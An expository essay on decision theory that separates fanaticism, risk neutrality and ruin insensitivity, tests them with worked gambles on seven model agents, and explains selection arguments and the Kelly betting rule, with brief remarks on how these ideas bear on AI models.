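# Fanaticism, risk neutrality and ruin insensitivity: what selection arguments show about each

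## What a selection argument claims, and about which agents

A selection argument is an argument that a process of survival, growth or choice among agents will make some disposition rare or common. Biologists reason this way about animals, economists about firms and investors, and now some writers about AI models. The familiar selection argument about risk starts from agents who maximise expected value, meaning they always pick the option with the best average outcome. Such an agent will stake everything it owns on any bet that is even slightly favourable. According to the online notes *The Kelly Criterion*, a gambler who keeps doing this will "almost certainly go broke". So competition will remove these agents and leave more careful ones.

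Witte, writing about the subprime crisis, suggests that competition among investors can favour those who seek risk, because survival may depend on raw payoffs and not on the utility each investor gets from them.

Neither version makes clear which trait competition removes or rewards, and there are at least three candidates. One is fanaticism, the willingness to give up a sure good for a chance, however small, of something vast. Another is risk neutrality about resources, where the agent values the millionth dollar as much as the first and so looks only at the average. A third is ruin insensitivity, where the agent does not mind its own elimination except for its effect on the other things it cares about.

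People often conflate fanaticism, risk neutrality and ruin insensitivity. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a 2023 essay, uses Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, as a cautionary example. He said he would keep taking double-or-nothing bets on the whole universe. Accepting that series of bets leaves him with a tiny chance of an enormous number of universes, which looks like fanaticism. He values the second universe as much as the first, which is risk neutrality. And since he would die if he lost the bet, he can't be much bothered by his own ruin, which is ruin insensitivity. Someone can object to one of these features without being committed to objecting to the other two.

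### Expected value and expected utility

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal about how companies should train AI systems, includes a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so an agent that maximizes expected money chooses it over the sure $40.

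Plenty of sensible people would take the $40. Decision theorists make room for them with a utility function, which assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x according to how strongly the agent prefers it. They then average those numbers instead of the dollars:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose utility is the square root of the money won. The sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the agent takes the $40. The agent is risk-averse in money because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility instead rises linearly with money, expected utility and expected money always give the same ranking, and the agent is risk-neutral.

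The idea goes back at least to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli argued that it makes sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average whoever holds it, but losing 9,000 would hurt the pauper more.

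This matters for the go-broke argument because the cautious agent who takes the $40 is also maximising an expectation. Expected utility theory puts very few limits on what the utilities are. They need not track money or be selfish. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who would rather sacrifice his life than let his child die. An agent can satisfy the theory whether it gives its own death an enormous negative utility, a modest one, or none. So the claim that expected utility maximisers go broke is true at most of those with certain utilities, facing certain bets.

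Fanaticism also depends on the utilities. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that certainly saves one life with others that offer a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, and so on down to a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷. If utility is proportional to lives saved, every one of these gambles is worth ten lives and is therefore better than the sure rescue. Wilkinson (2022) defends this kind of verdict in *In defence of fanaticism*. If utility has a ceiling, so that no outcome is worth more than a thousand times as much as saving one person, then any gamble with less than a one in a thousand chance of success is worse than the sure rescue.

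### Average, median and geometric mean

Going broke usually takes more than one bet, so the average for a single round is not enough information. Suppose a bet multiplies all the agent's money by 3 or by 0.2, with equal chance. The average multiplier is (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6, a gain of 60% a round. If the agent starts with $100 and takes the bet twice, the four equally likely results are $900, $60, $60 and $4. Their average is $256, which is $100 × 1.6², but their median, the middle result, is $60.

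Median wealth here follows the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(3 × 0.2), or about 0.77. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.6, in either order, so over equal numbers of wins and losses wealth shrinks by the equivalent of about 23% a round. The growth rate of wealth is the long-run average change per round in its logarithm. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the growth rate under this bet is the average of ln 3 and ln 0.2, or about −0.26.

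| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $256 | $60 |
| 10 | about $11,000 | $7.78 |
| 100 | about $2.6 × 10²² | less than a billionth of a dollar |

After ten rounds the agent has lost money in 62% of possible histories, and after a hundred rounds in 97%. The average still rises because a few histories end in very large gains. Winning all ten rounds has a 1 in 1,024 chance and turns the $100 into $5.9 million, and that single history accounts for more than half of the ten-round average. Reinvesting for ten rounds therefore creates a longshot (a very small chance of a very large payoff), even though no single round contains one.

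Collins, in *Ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 people playing a milder version. Each began with $100 and flipped a coin 100 times, gaining 50% of their wealth on heads and losing 40% on tails. They finished with a mean of $16,697 and a median of 52 cents. The richest person held $117 million, which was 70% of all the money. That fortune pushed the simulated mean above the theoretical average of about $13,150. Without it, the mean drops to around $5,000.

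None of this happens if the stake stays fixed. Suppose an agent with enough money to cover any losses bets $100 each time on the 3-or-0.2 gamble, so that it gains $200 or loses $80. Ten rounds add $600 on average, and the median outcome, five wins and five losses, also adds $600. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call this additive repetition and the earlier case multiplicative repetition. They argue that a gamble is underspecified unless we know which applies.

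Shrinking wealth is also different from ruin, which is the agent's elimination or the loss of everything it could stake again. In the 3-or-0.2 bet, nobody reaches zero, because a loser keeps a fifth of the stake and can bet that. In the game in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, heads triples the wager and tails takes all of it. For someone who wagers everything, the average multiplier is 1.5 but the geometric mean is zero, and the first tails leaves them with nothing to bet.

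### The parts of a selection argument

To get from this arithmetic to a claim about which agents will be around later, an author has to specify a population, a selected quantity, a source of risk, a measure of success, and a conclusion about some disposition.

Selection can favour a disposition only if the population contains both that disposition and rivals to it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that the economist Armen Alchian, whose 1950 paper made selection by profit a standard idea, recognised this. Profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, so selection will favour some firms even if none of them maximises profit.

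Agents must also keep their dispositions or pass them on. The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, differences in survival and reproduction that go with the variation, and inheritance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). These are not quite sufficient. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that the parents with many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them, so a trait can do well in each generation and still not spread. Modellers often assume that this does not happen. In Brennan and Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), for example, individuals start with arbitrary behaviours in a choice between two options, and their offspring behave exactly as they did.

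The selected quantity is whatever the process increases, such as offspring in biology, or wealth share or retained earnings in a market. The agents need not want it. Where buyers do the selecting, it is whatever they pay for, which varies from buyer to buyer. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) applies this to AI models and finds the pressures mostly benign, but notes that armies also buy models and value obedience to an extreme degree. *The Selfish Machine* makes the related point that people with foresight could select AI systems for docility even in a ruthless market.

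To understand the source of risk, one needs to know which gambles the agents face, whether they reinvest their winnings, whether a single loss can eliminate them, and whether they win and lose together. Collins imagines a population in which one type always accepts a coin-flip bet that gains 50% or loses 40%, another type always refuses it, and the number of children each agent has depends on the result. Which type takes over depends on whether siblings all share one coin flip or each get their own.

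The same outcome can favor different agents depending on how success is measured. Suppose 1,024 agents take the 3-or-0.2 bet for ten rounds while another 1,024 keep their $100. Suppose also that each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wins and losses falls to exactly one bettor, and that anyone who finishes with less than a dollar drops out. Then 638 bettors and all 1,024 abstainers remain, so the abstainers win by headcount. But the bettors own about $11.3 million and the abstainers own $102,400, so the bettors are ahead by a factor of 110 in total wealth or share of wealth. Commenters on the essay *Weird things about money* faced this ambiguity when they asked what it means for one type of bettor to dominate a market. They had to distinguish the number of bettors still in play, the money each type holds in most possible histories, and the money each type holds across all histories added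 together.

A selection argument also needs a step from behaviour to disposition, because selection works on what agents do. Alchian thought the reasoning or motive behind a firm's profits made no difference. Similarly, one agent may refuse the 3-or-0.2 bet because its utility flattens out as it gets richer, and another because it follows a crude rule against gambling, but the two will fare identically as long as they refuse the same bets. If the agents that refuse the bet win, a pattern of betting has disappeared. Whether risk neutrality, fanaticism or ruin insensitivity has also disappeared depends on which of them produced that pattern.

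### Common agents and rational agents

Even a sound selection argument only supports a prediction about which agents will be common, and doesn't show whether those agents choose well. Economists have mostly used such arguments for prediction. Milton Friedman, as Blume and Easley quote him, argued that an economist may accept the hypothesis of profit maximisation because it summarises the conditions for survival, regardless of how managers actually think.

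In the comments under *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a commenter and the essay's author disagree about whether a bettor called Bob should regret his strategy. Bob cares only about his average winnings, so he stakes everything he has on a favourable bet in every round and is almost certainly broke by the end. The commenter argues that Bob has nothing to regret, because he would have picked this strategy over every other even if he had seen the full range of results in advance, given how much he wins in the rare histories where he is still playing. The author replies that Bob surely wants the most money he can actually get, and that a strategy that leaves him with nothing in nearly every history is an odd way to get it.

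The reply is a good objection to anyone who ascribes linear utility to a real person, and Bob's defender concedes that nobody has such a utility function. But the reply is a claim about what Bob wants. If he does value money linearly, he knowingly accepted the odds of going broke, and the fact that agents like him become scarce gives him no reason to choose differently.

Peters and Gell-Mann propose to define rationality as maximising the growth of wealth over time, because a decision-maker lives through one history and cannot share resources with copies of himself in the others. This is sensible advice for someone who faces many compounding bets and cares how things usually turn out. It leads to the Kelly rule, which sizes bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. But as a definition of rationality, it seems to assume a concern with typical histories that Bob lacks.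 *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* similarly objects that although most runs of 100 fair flips contain about 50 heads, the best plan for exactly 50 heads need not be close to the best plan overall. Peters and Gell-Mann admit that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, such as a bet on a coin toss after which the player dies.

Defenders of expected utility also have a long-run argument. By the law of large numbers, the average utility per trial over many independent trials will very probably be close to its expected value, which makes maximising expected utility look like good policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requires the trials to be independent and a prize to add the same utility whatever the agent has already won. Even then, many decisions, such as whom to marry, come up only once or twice in a life.

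The prediction can matter by itself to someone who builds or oversees agents. The essay about Bob raises the concern that developers will wrap a language model in naive expectation maximisation and create an agent that exhausts its resources. Those resources would be gone even if the agent, like Bob, stood by its choices.

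## Three test gambles that tell the dispositions apart

Agents can refuse the same bet for different reasons. To find out which reason an agent has, a tester has to change one feature of the gamble and keep the rest the same.

Seven agents with simple preferences show how this works. Five of them care about the money in their own hands and differ only in the utility they get from wealth w:

- linear: u(w) = w
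- capped: linear up to $1 million, with nothing added above that
- square root: u(w) = √w
- logarithmic: u(w) = ln w
- exponential: u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The exponential function is 0 for an agent with nothing and rises towards 1 without reaching it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains language models towards this function in an equivalent form. The sixth agent wants some goal achieved and doesn't care who achieves it. The seventh agent values money linearly but will never risk its survival.

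### Fanaticism: shrink the chance

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. V can depend on ε and v, so an agent can turn down a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars and still be fanatical, provided some larger finite sum at the same odds would change its mind.

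The test for fanaticism follows from its definition. We fix what the agent gives up, choose a probability of winning, and ask whether any finite payoff would make the agent take the gamble. We then repeat this with smaller probabilities. If the agent isn't fanatical, then for some sacrifice we will eventually reach a positive probability at which no finite payoff is enough.

For expected utility maximisers, a little algebra replaces the repetition. Suppose the agent has wealth w, ends up with W if the gamble succeeds, and keeps a floor of f if it fails. It accepts a chance p of success when

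p·u(W) + (1 − p)·u(f) > u(w)

which is the same as

u(W) > u(f) + [u(w) − u(f)] / p

The right-hand side grows without limit as p shrinks. If utility is unbounded above, then for every p some W has a utility greater than the right-hand side. If utility has an upper bound B, no W does once p falls below [u(w) − u(f)] / [B − u(f)]. So an expected utility maximiser whose floor has finite utility is fanatical about gains exactly when its utility is unbounded above.

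Now suppose each agent stakes everything it owns on a one-in-a-million chance, so that f is zero. The linear agent requires a payoff of more than a million times its wealth. The square-root agent needs √W to be more than a million times √w, so it requires more than a trillion times its wealth. If each starts with $10, the linear agent requires more than $10 million and the square-root agent more than $10 trillion. Both agents are fanatical, even though the square-root agent requires a much larger payoff.

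The capped agent with $10 won't stake all of it on a chance below 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. It will stake everything on a 1 in 50,000 chance if the prize is above $500,000, but it refuses a one-in-a-million chance of any sum. If the stake is only 50 cents, it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a bit over $500,000 but refuses a one-in-ten-million chance of any sum. A tester who tried only the 50-cent stake at one in a million would misclassify it.

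The exponential agent stops gambling much sooner as the chance of winning falls. With $10 and a floor of zero, it needs a chance above 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so no prize, however large, will get it to stake its $10 on a 9% chance.

#### Why the floor matters

The logarithmic agent's choice depends on what it keeps if it loses. If it is sure to keep some of its wealth, it accepts even a tiny chance of winning, provided the prize is large enough. If there is any chance it will be left with nothing, it refuses, whatever the odds or the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who tested it only with all-or-nothing bets would therefore conclude that it was the least fanatical of the agents.

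If the agent keeps half its wealth when it loses, the inequality becomes ln(W/w) > 999,999 × ln 2, so it will take the one-in-a-million chance if winning leaves it with more than 2^999,999 times its present wealth. That number has about 300,000 digits, but the definition requires only that it be finite. If the agent risks only 1% of its wealth, the multiple falls to about 10^4,365.

Wilkinson's definition covers these cases because its "value 0" is only a point on a scale, and can stand for an outcome with vast numbers of happy lives or one with vast suffering. A fanatic must therefore take the longshot however good or bad the outcome of losing would be. The logarithmic agent takes it whenever losing would leave it with more than zero wealth, so it seems most accurate to call it fanatical short of ruin.

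This is a problem for an argument that fanatics go broke. The logarithmic agent can lose one longshot after another and always have something left, because it never stakes everything when it can choose its own stake. However, nobody will ever see it accept these bets. Wilkinson mentions that 10^100 already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

#### Fanaticism about losses

Fanaticism can also be defined for losses. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, counts an agent as negatively fanatical if, for any sure loss and any chance above zero, the agent ranks that chance of some large enough loss as worse than the sure loss. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, likewise asks how much to give up for a tiny chance of an astronomical gain or to avoid a tiny chance of an astronomical loss.

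The exponential agent looks less moderate when it faces losses. If it has $2,000, it will pay $10 to get rid of a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,157, although the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) calls a utility function bounded only if it has both an upper and a lower limit. The exponential function has a lower limit as long as wealth can't fall below zero. If the agent has unlimited credit, there is no lower limit, and for any probability, however small, some debt is large enough for the agent to worry about.

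### Risk neutrality: keep the average, change the scale

A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles over resources by their averages alone. If the agent maximises expected utility, its utility function is u(w) = a + bw, where w is the amount of resources and b is above zero.

The earlier choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing needs three changes to serve as a test of risk neutrality. The sure amount should equal the gamble's average payoff of $50, because at $40 a slightly risk-averse agent would also gamble. The test should be run at several scales, because an agent might be risk-neutral about $100 but not about $1 million. The losing outcome should also leave the agent with something. Otherwise, an agent that owns nothing else faces ruin as well as variation in its wealth, and its choice reflects its attitudes to both.

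One test gamble is a coin flip that either halves an agent's wealth w or raises it to 1.5w. The test is to find the sure level of wealth that the agent values exactly as much as the flip. For a risk-neutral agent, that level is w.

| Utility | Flip between $5 and $15 | Flip between $500 and $1,500 | Flip between $500,000 and $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $10 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Capped at $1 million | $10 | $1,000 | $750,000 |
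| Square root | $9.33 | $933 | about $933,000 |
| Logarithmic | $8.66 | $866 | about $866,000 |
| Exponential | $9.88 | $569 | $500,069 |

Only the linear agent passes the test at every scale. The square-root and logarithmic agents value the flip below its expected value by the same proportion at every scale. The exponential agent looks nearly risk-neutral if it is tested with only a few dollars, but it values the largest flip at just $69 more than the worst outcome.

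The capped agent passes the first two tests and fails the third. It would also pass a test at $10 million, because $5 million and $15 million are both above its cap and so are worth the same to it. A tester can detect its departure from risk neutrality only with gambles that have outcomes on both sides of the cap.

The agent that wants only its goal has no fixed attitude to risking money. Suppose the goal costs $100 and nobody else will pay for it. If the agent has $50, it will trade all of it for a 10% chance of $100, because $50 can't buy the goal. If it has $100, it will refuse a fair flip between $50 and $150. It seeks risk in the first case and avoids it in the second because of the goal's price. The agent that never risks its survival makes the same choices as the linear agent, because no flip in the table threatens its survival.

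### Ruin insensitivity: change only who survives

Each outcome is a pair (x, s), where x is everything the agent values apart from its own survival and s is whether it survives. An agent is ruin-insensitive if, for every x, it gives (x, survives) and (x, eliminated) the same utility. We can test an agent that wants a disease eradicated by comparing the utility it gives to a world where the disease disappears and the agent survives with the utility it gives to a world where the disease disappears just as soon but the agent is eliminated.

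Holding the goal fixed is hard because agents usually contribute to their own goals. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of eradicating the disease, and a successor would have a 50% chance. Even if the agent has no attachment to itself, it will resist elimination, because that would lower the chance of success by ten percentage points. If the successor were equally capable, it wouldn't resist. So an agent's protecting itself doesn't show that it minds ruin.

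Self-sacrifice is weak evidence too, because the agent may mind ruin and still think the gain was worth it. The price of ruin, which is the gain needed to make an agent accept a given chance of ruin, helps to separate these cases. Take an agent whose utility is linear in its goal and which values its own survival as much as c units of that goal. Offer it a gamble that eliminates it with probability r, leaving the goal where it was, and otherwise adds g units to the goal. It accepts when (1 − r)g > rc, so its price is

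g = rc / (1 − r)

If c is 1,000, the agent requires about 111 extra units to accept a 10% chance of ruin, 1,000 units for a 50% chance, and 99,000 for a 99% chance. This agent minds ruin but will risk it for a large enough gain. If c is zero, the agent requires no extra units at any r, because it doesn't mind ruin.

The two agents can look alike when the risk of ruin is small. If the chance of ruin is one in a million, the first agent values avoiding it at a thousandth of a unit, which an observer might easily miss. The difference becomes visible when the chance of ruin is higher.

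#### What the money agents charge

The five money agents care about money in their own hands, so they lose all of it if they are eliminated. Setting f = 0 in the earlier inequality gives the payoff each one needs to accept a risk of ruin. With $100, the linear agent accepts a 50% chance of ruin if winning leaves it with more than $200, and the square-root agent accepts if winning leaves it with more than $400. The logarithmic agent refuses however large the prize.

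The exponential agent accepts a chance r of ruin, for a large enough prize, only if r is below e^(−0.01w):

| Wealth | Largest chance of ruin it will accept for any prize |
|---|---|
| $10 | 90.5% |
| $100 | 36.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.0045% |

With $10, then, this agent accepts a 90% chance of ruin for a 10% chance of any sum above $303, because it has so little to lose. It is risk-averse at every scale and isn't fanatical, yet one such gamble would ruin nine out of ten copies of it. A selection process that removes agents when they go broke could therefore remove many risk-averse ones, particularly those that start out poor.

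The capped agent behaves similarly. With $10, it will accept a chance of ruin of up to 99.999%, but with $900,000, it will accept only up to 10%. Once it has reached its cap, no prize will make it accept any chance of ruin.

If the linear agent counts a successor's dollars exactly as it counts its own, only its result on the ruin test changes. It is still risk-neutral and fanatical, but it no longer cares whether it survives to hold the money, so it is now ruin-insensitive as well.

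#### Accepting almost certain death while valuing life

Kosonen retells a story from Beckstead and Thomas that shows where repeatedly accepting slightly lower odds for a much larger payoff can lead. Someone with one year to live meets the devil, who offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. She accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and keeps offering ten times as many years for each further 0.1% reduction. After about 50,000 trades, she has a chance of less than one in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and she soon dies.

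She cares only about staying alive, so she is about as sensitive to ruin as anyone could be. She accepts almost certain death because she is fanatical, and each extra stretch of life is worth more to her than the added risk. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, she could have stopped at ten billion years with a better than 99% chance of getting them.

#### Refusing every chance of ruin

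The agent that never risks its survival violates Continuity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory in the version Kosonen gives. No finite sum would get it to accept any chance of elimination. Under Continuity, if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must also prefer some gamble between X and Z, with a chance of Z above zero, to Y. Let X be survival with $2, Y survival with $1, and Z elimination. The agent prefers Y to every such gamble, so no utility function with finite values can represent its preferences. The logarithmic agent also violates Continuity if zero wealth counts as a possible outcome.

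Probably no real agent could live this way. Almost everything carries some risk of death, so the agent would always have to choose the option with the lowest risk, whatever else it had to give up. Even people who say they would never risk their lives for money accept a small risk of death when they drive to work.

### The seven agents compared

| Agent | Fanatical about gains? | Risk-neutral? | Price of ruin |
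|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | Yes | Finite for every chance short of certainty |
| Capped | No | Only below the cap | Finite up to a limit that falls as wealth rises, then more than any gain |
| Square root | Yes | No | Finite for every chance short of certainty, and higher than the linear agent's |
| Logarithmic | Yes, if it keeps something when it loses | No | More than any gain |
| Exponential | No | No, though nearly so for small sums | Finite below e^(−0.01w), then more than any gain |
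| Wants its goal achieved by anyone | No | No | Nothing |
| Linear, never risks survival | Yes, if it is sure to survive | Yes, if it is sure to survive | More than any gain |

The agent that wants only its goal assigns just two utilities, one to success and one to failure. No payoff can improve on success, so the agent isn't fanatical.

Risk neutrality implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how much of the resource there could be. As Baker notes, an agent that values a good linearly and pursues it risk-neutrally has an unbounded utility function. Fanaticism doesn't imply risk neutrality, since the square-root agent is fanatical and risk-averse. Neither trait implies ruin insensitivity, since the only ruin-insensitive agent in the table is neither fanatical nor risk-neutral.

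A process that eliminated risk-neutral agents could still leave fanatics with square-root utility in place, because they are risk-averse. If a process favoured risk-neutral betting with ordinary sums, it would favour the capped agent as much as the linear one, so it wouldn't show that selection favours fanaticism.

### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Most people find it absurd to give up a sure good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a greater one. Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive, but defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His simplest argument is the one in the deathbed story. Each trade looks like an improvement, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A should be better than C. Wilkinson's version starts by comparing one life saved for certain with 10^10 lives saved with probability 0.999999. After enough such trades, a minuscule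 chance of saving an enormous number of lives ranks above the sure rescue. To stop the sequence, one has to say that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson concedes that some people will readily accept this.

Wilkinson next argues that the ranking of moral gambles shouldn't depend on their scale. The exponential agent prefers a 10% chance of $400 to a sure $10, but it prefers a sure $100 to a 10% chance of $4,000, so multiplying every amount by ten reverses its choice. Wilkinson accepts this for dollars, since the first dollar may well matter more than the hundredth, but he objects to it for moral value, because each additional life should count for as much as the one before. A view can reject fanaticism and keep the ranking the same at every scale, but then there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes,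 such that the slightest good at the higher probability is no worse than any good, however large, at the lower one.

This part of the defence seems strong for an agent trying to save lives, but it gives an agent that manages money no reason to be fanatical about money.

Another argument uses places that nobody can affect, and Kosonen presents a version with small numbers. Safe produces one happy life for certain, while Risky has a 28% chance of producing four. Suppose a distant planet will have no happy lives in exactly the cases where Risky would succeed, and is otherwise equally likely to have one, two or three (24% overall for each). The totals are then as follows.

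| Total happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plus the planet | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Risky plus the planet | 24% | 24% | 24% | 28% |

Risky now looks better whatever one's attitude to risk, because it differs from the other option only in moving 4% of the probability from one life to four. If the planet is irrelevant to the choice, Risky must also be better without it. With more possibilities for the planet, the same reasoning implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain.

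Wilkinson similarly concludes that someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let her choice depend on how uncertain she is about the value of events in ancient Egypt, which she can't affect.

The weak point is the principle that unaffected places never matter. Kosonen reports a proof by Russell that the principle contradicts the dominance reasoning in the table once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. One could restrict the principle to finite gambles, but it is hard to see what would justify it only there.

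Infinite gambles also create a problem specific to fanatics. Suppose a ticket creates 2^n + 1 happy lives, where n is the number of coin flips until the first heads. A fanatic considers the ticket better than any result it can produce, so once she knows her result, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new ticket of a slightly worse kind. Because she can foresee this, she will pay $50 beforehand to block the swap, even though she could have kept the original ticket for free.

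### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Bounded utility avoids fanaticism, but it can lead an agent to refuse excellent odds. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) compares saving a thousand lives for certain with a 90% chance of producing 10^27 lives. If saving the thousand already brings utility close to its upper bound, the agent must choose the thousand. The exponential agent does the same with money, preferring a sure $1,000 to a 90% chance of any sum, however large. Barrett thinks bounding utility misses what bothered people about fanaticism, which was the tiny chances.

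The other main remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold. Kosonen lists past suggestions for where to put it:

- Buffon: 1 in 10,000
- Condorcet: 1 in 144,768
- Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion

None of these removes the difficulty entirely. If utility is unbounded, a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure good. The result can also depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, since a detailed enough description makes every outcome improbable.

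A more careful version of discounting ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble's range of values. Barrett shows that this version is sensitive to background chances. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever anyone does. A project that adds one chance in 10^18 of the same outcome is then not discounted, because the outcome is no longer improbable. Barrett prefers to discount tiny chances of making a large difference, which deals with this case. He argues that fanatics face the remaining problems too.

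Ignoring small chances also affects how an agent treats its own ruin. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people disregard. But an agent that disregards an extra risk of death just under that size every day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, has a 63% chance of dying from it. The agent would pass the test for fanaticism and may value its survival very highly, but if it judges each day separately, it will accept all of those risks for almost no benefit.

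## Repeated bets with reinvested winnings

An agent that keeps betting has to decide how much of its wealth to risk each time. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works this out for an agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Kelly's example is a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire were always accurate, he would stake everything on each game and double his money every time. Kelly asked how much the gambler should bet if the wire is sometimes wrong.

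### Deriving the Kelly rule

Suppose a bet wins with chance p at odds of b, so that each dollar staked either gains b dollars or disappears. The agent stakes the same fraction f of its wealth in every round. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so W wins and L losses multiply it by

(1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L

To get the growth rate, we take the logarithm and divide by the number of rounds. Over many rounds the share of wins approaches p, so the growth rate approaches

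g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This curve has a single peak, where its slope is zero:

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Multiplying out gives bf = pb − (1 − p), and therefore

f = p − (1 − p)/b

If the bet is unfavourable on average, the formula gives a negative number and the agent should stake nothing. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, describe the stake as the edge divided by the odds, where the edge is the average gain per dollar staked. For an even-money bet, b is 1 and the stake is 2p − 1. An agent betting on a coin that wins 60% of the time should therefore stake 20% of its wealth.

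The function g is also the expected change in log wealth from one round, so an agent with logarithmic utility chooses the Kelly stake. Kelly's own reason for using logarithms was that they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that this reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

### A hundred bets on a 60% coin

Suppose several agents each bet 100 times at even money on a coin flip that they win 60% of the time, and each stakes a fixed share of its current wealth on every bet. The table gives their final wealth as a multiple of their starting wealth.

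| Share staked | Average | Median | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 94% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 50 | 7.5 | 82% |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 | 46% |
| 50% | 13,800 | 0.03 | 24% |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 | 6.5 in 10^23 |

Average wealth rises with the stake, because every extra dollar staked adds 20 cents on average. Median wealth peaks at the Kelly stake and then falls sharply. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, describes a critical fraction, about 39% for this coin, above which wealth tends to zero even though every bet is favourable. An agent that stakes half its wealth never goes broke, but it typically ends up with 3 cents for every dollar it started with.

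The agent that stakes everything has money left only if it wins all 100 bets, and then it has about 1.3 × 10^30 times its starting wealth. The average of 83 million comes entirely from that one outcome. Györfi and Kevei point out in *St. Petersburg portfolio games* that expected wealth can grow exponentially while actual wealth goes to zero with probability one.

Starting with many of these agents doesn't prevent ruin for long. If a million of them each bet on their own coin, then after 40 rounds their expected wealth is nearly 1,500 times what they started with, but there is only about a 1 in 750 chance that any of them still has money.

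### The same coin with fixed stakes

At the end of his paper, Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He says this gambler should maximise his expected winnings every week. With probability one, he will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

A risk-neutral bettor who stakes one unit on the 60% coin in each of 100 rounds gains 20 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.8. The chance of a net loss is under 2%.

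Which of two bets is better can depend on whether bettors stake a fixed amount or reinvest their winnings. Compare the coin with a bet that wins 20% of the time at 6 to 1. The second bet gains 40 cents per dollar on average and the coin gains only 20, so a risk-neutral bettor with a dollar a week to stake chooses the second. This bettor has about a 75% chance of being ahead of someone who chose the coin after 100 weeks, and about a 98% chance after 1,000 weeks. But if both reinvest and size their stakes by the Kelly rule, the coin is better, with a growth rate of about 2.0% a round against 1.2% for the second bet.

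So a process that rewards accumulated winnings favours risk neutrality when stakes are fixed, and penalises it when agents can reinvest everything. People may adjust their choices accordingly. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it. If that holds more widely, someone's choices in one kind of gamble are poor evidence of a fixed attitude towards risk.

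### The Kelly–Breiman result

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who always stake a fixed fraction. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to any strategy, including those that change with past results. Let S\* be the wealth of the agent that maximises expected log wealth, and S the wealth of a rival facing the same bets. Breiman proved that, with probability one, S/S\* converges to a finite limit, and that the expected value of this limit is at most 1. If the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without limit, S\*/S goes to infinity. He also showed that the log-maximising strategy has the shortest expected time to reach a distant enough target.

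The theorem assumes that the agents face the same independent bets repeatedly, can reinvest what they win, and can stake any fraction of their wealth, however small. According to Thorp, the bets can change between periods and can depend on each other to some extent. The assumptions that agents can reinvest and control the size of their stakes are harder to relax, and Kelly called them the essential requirements.

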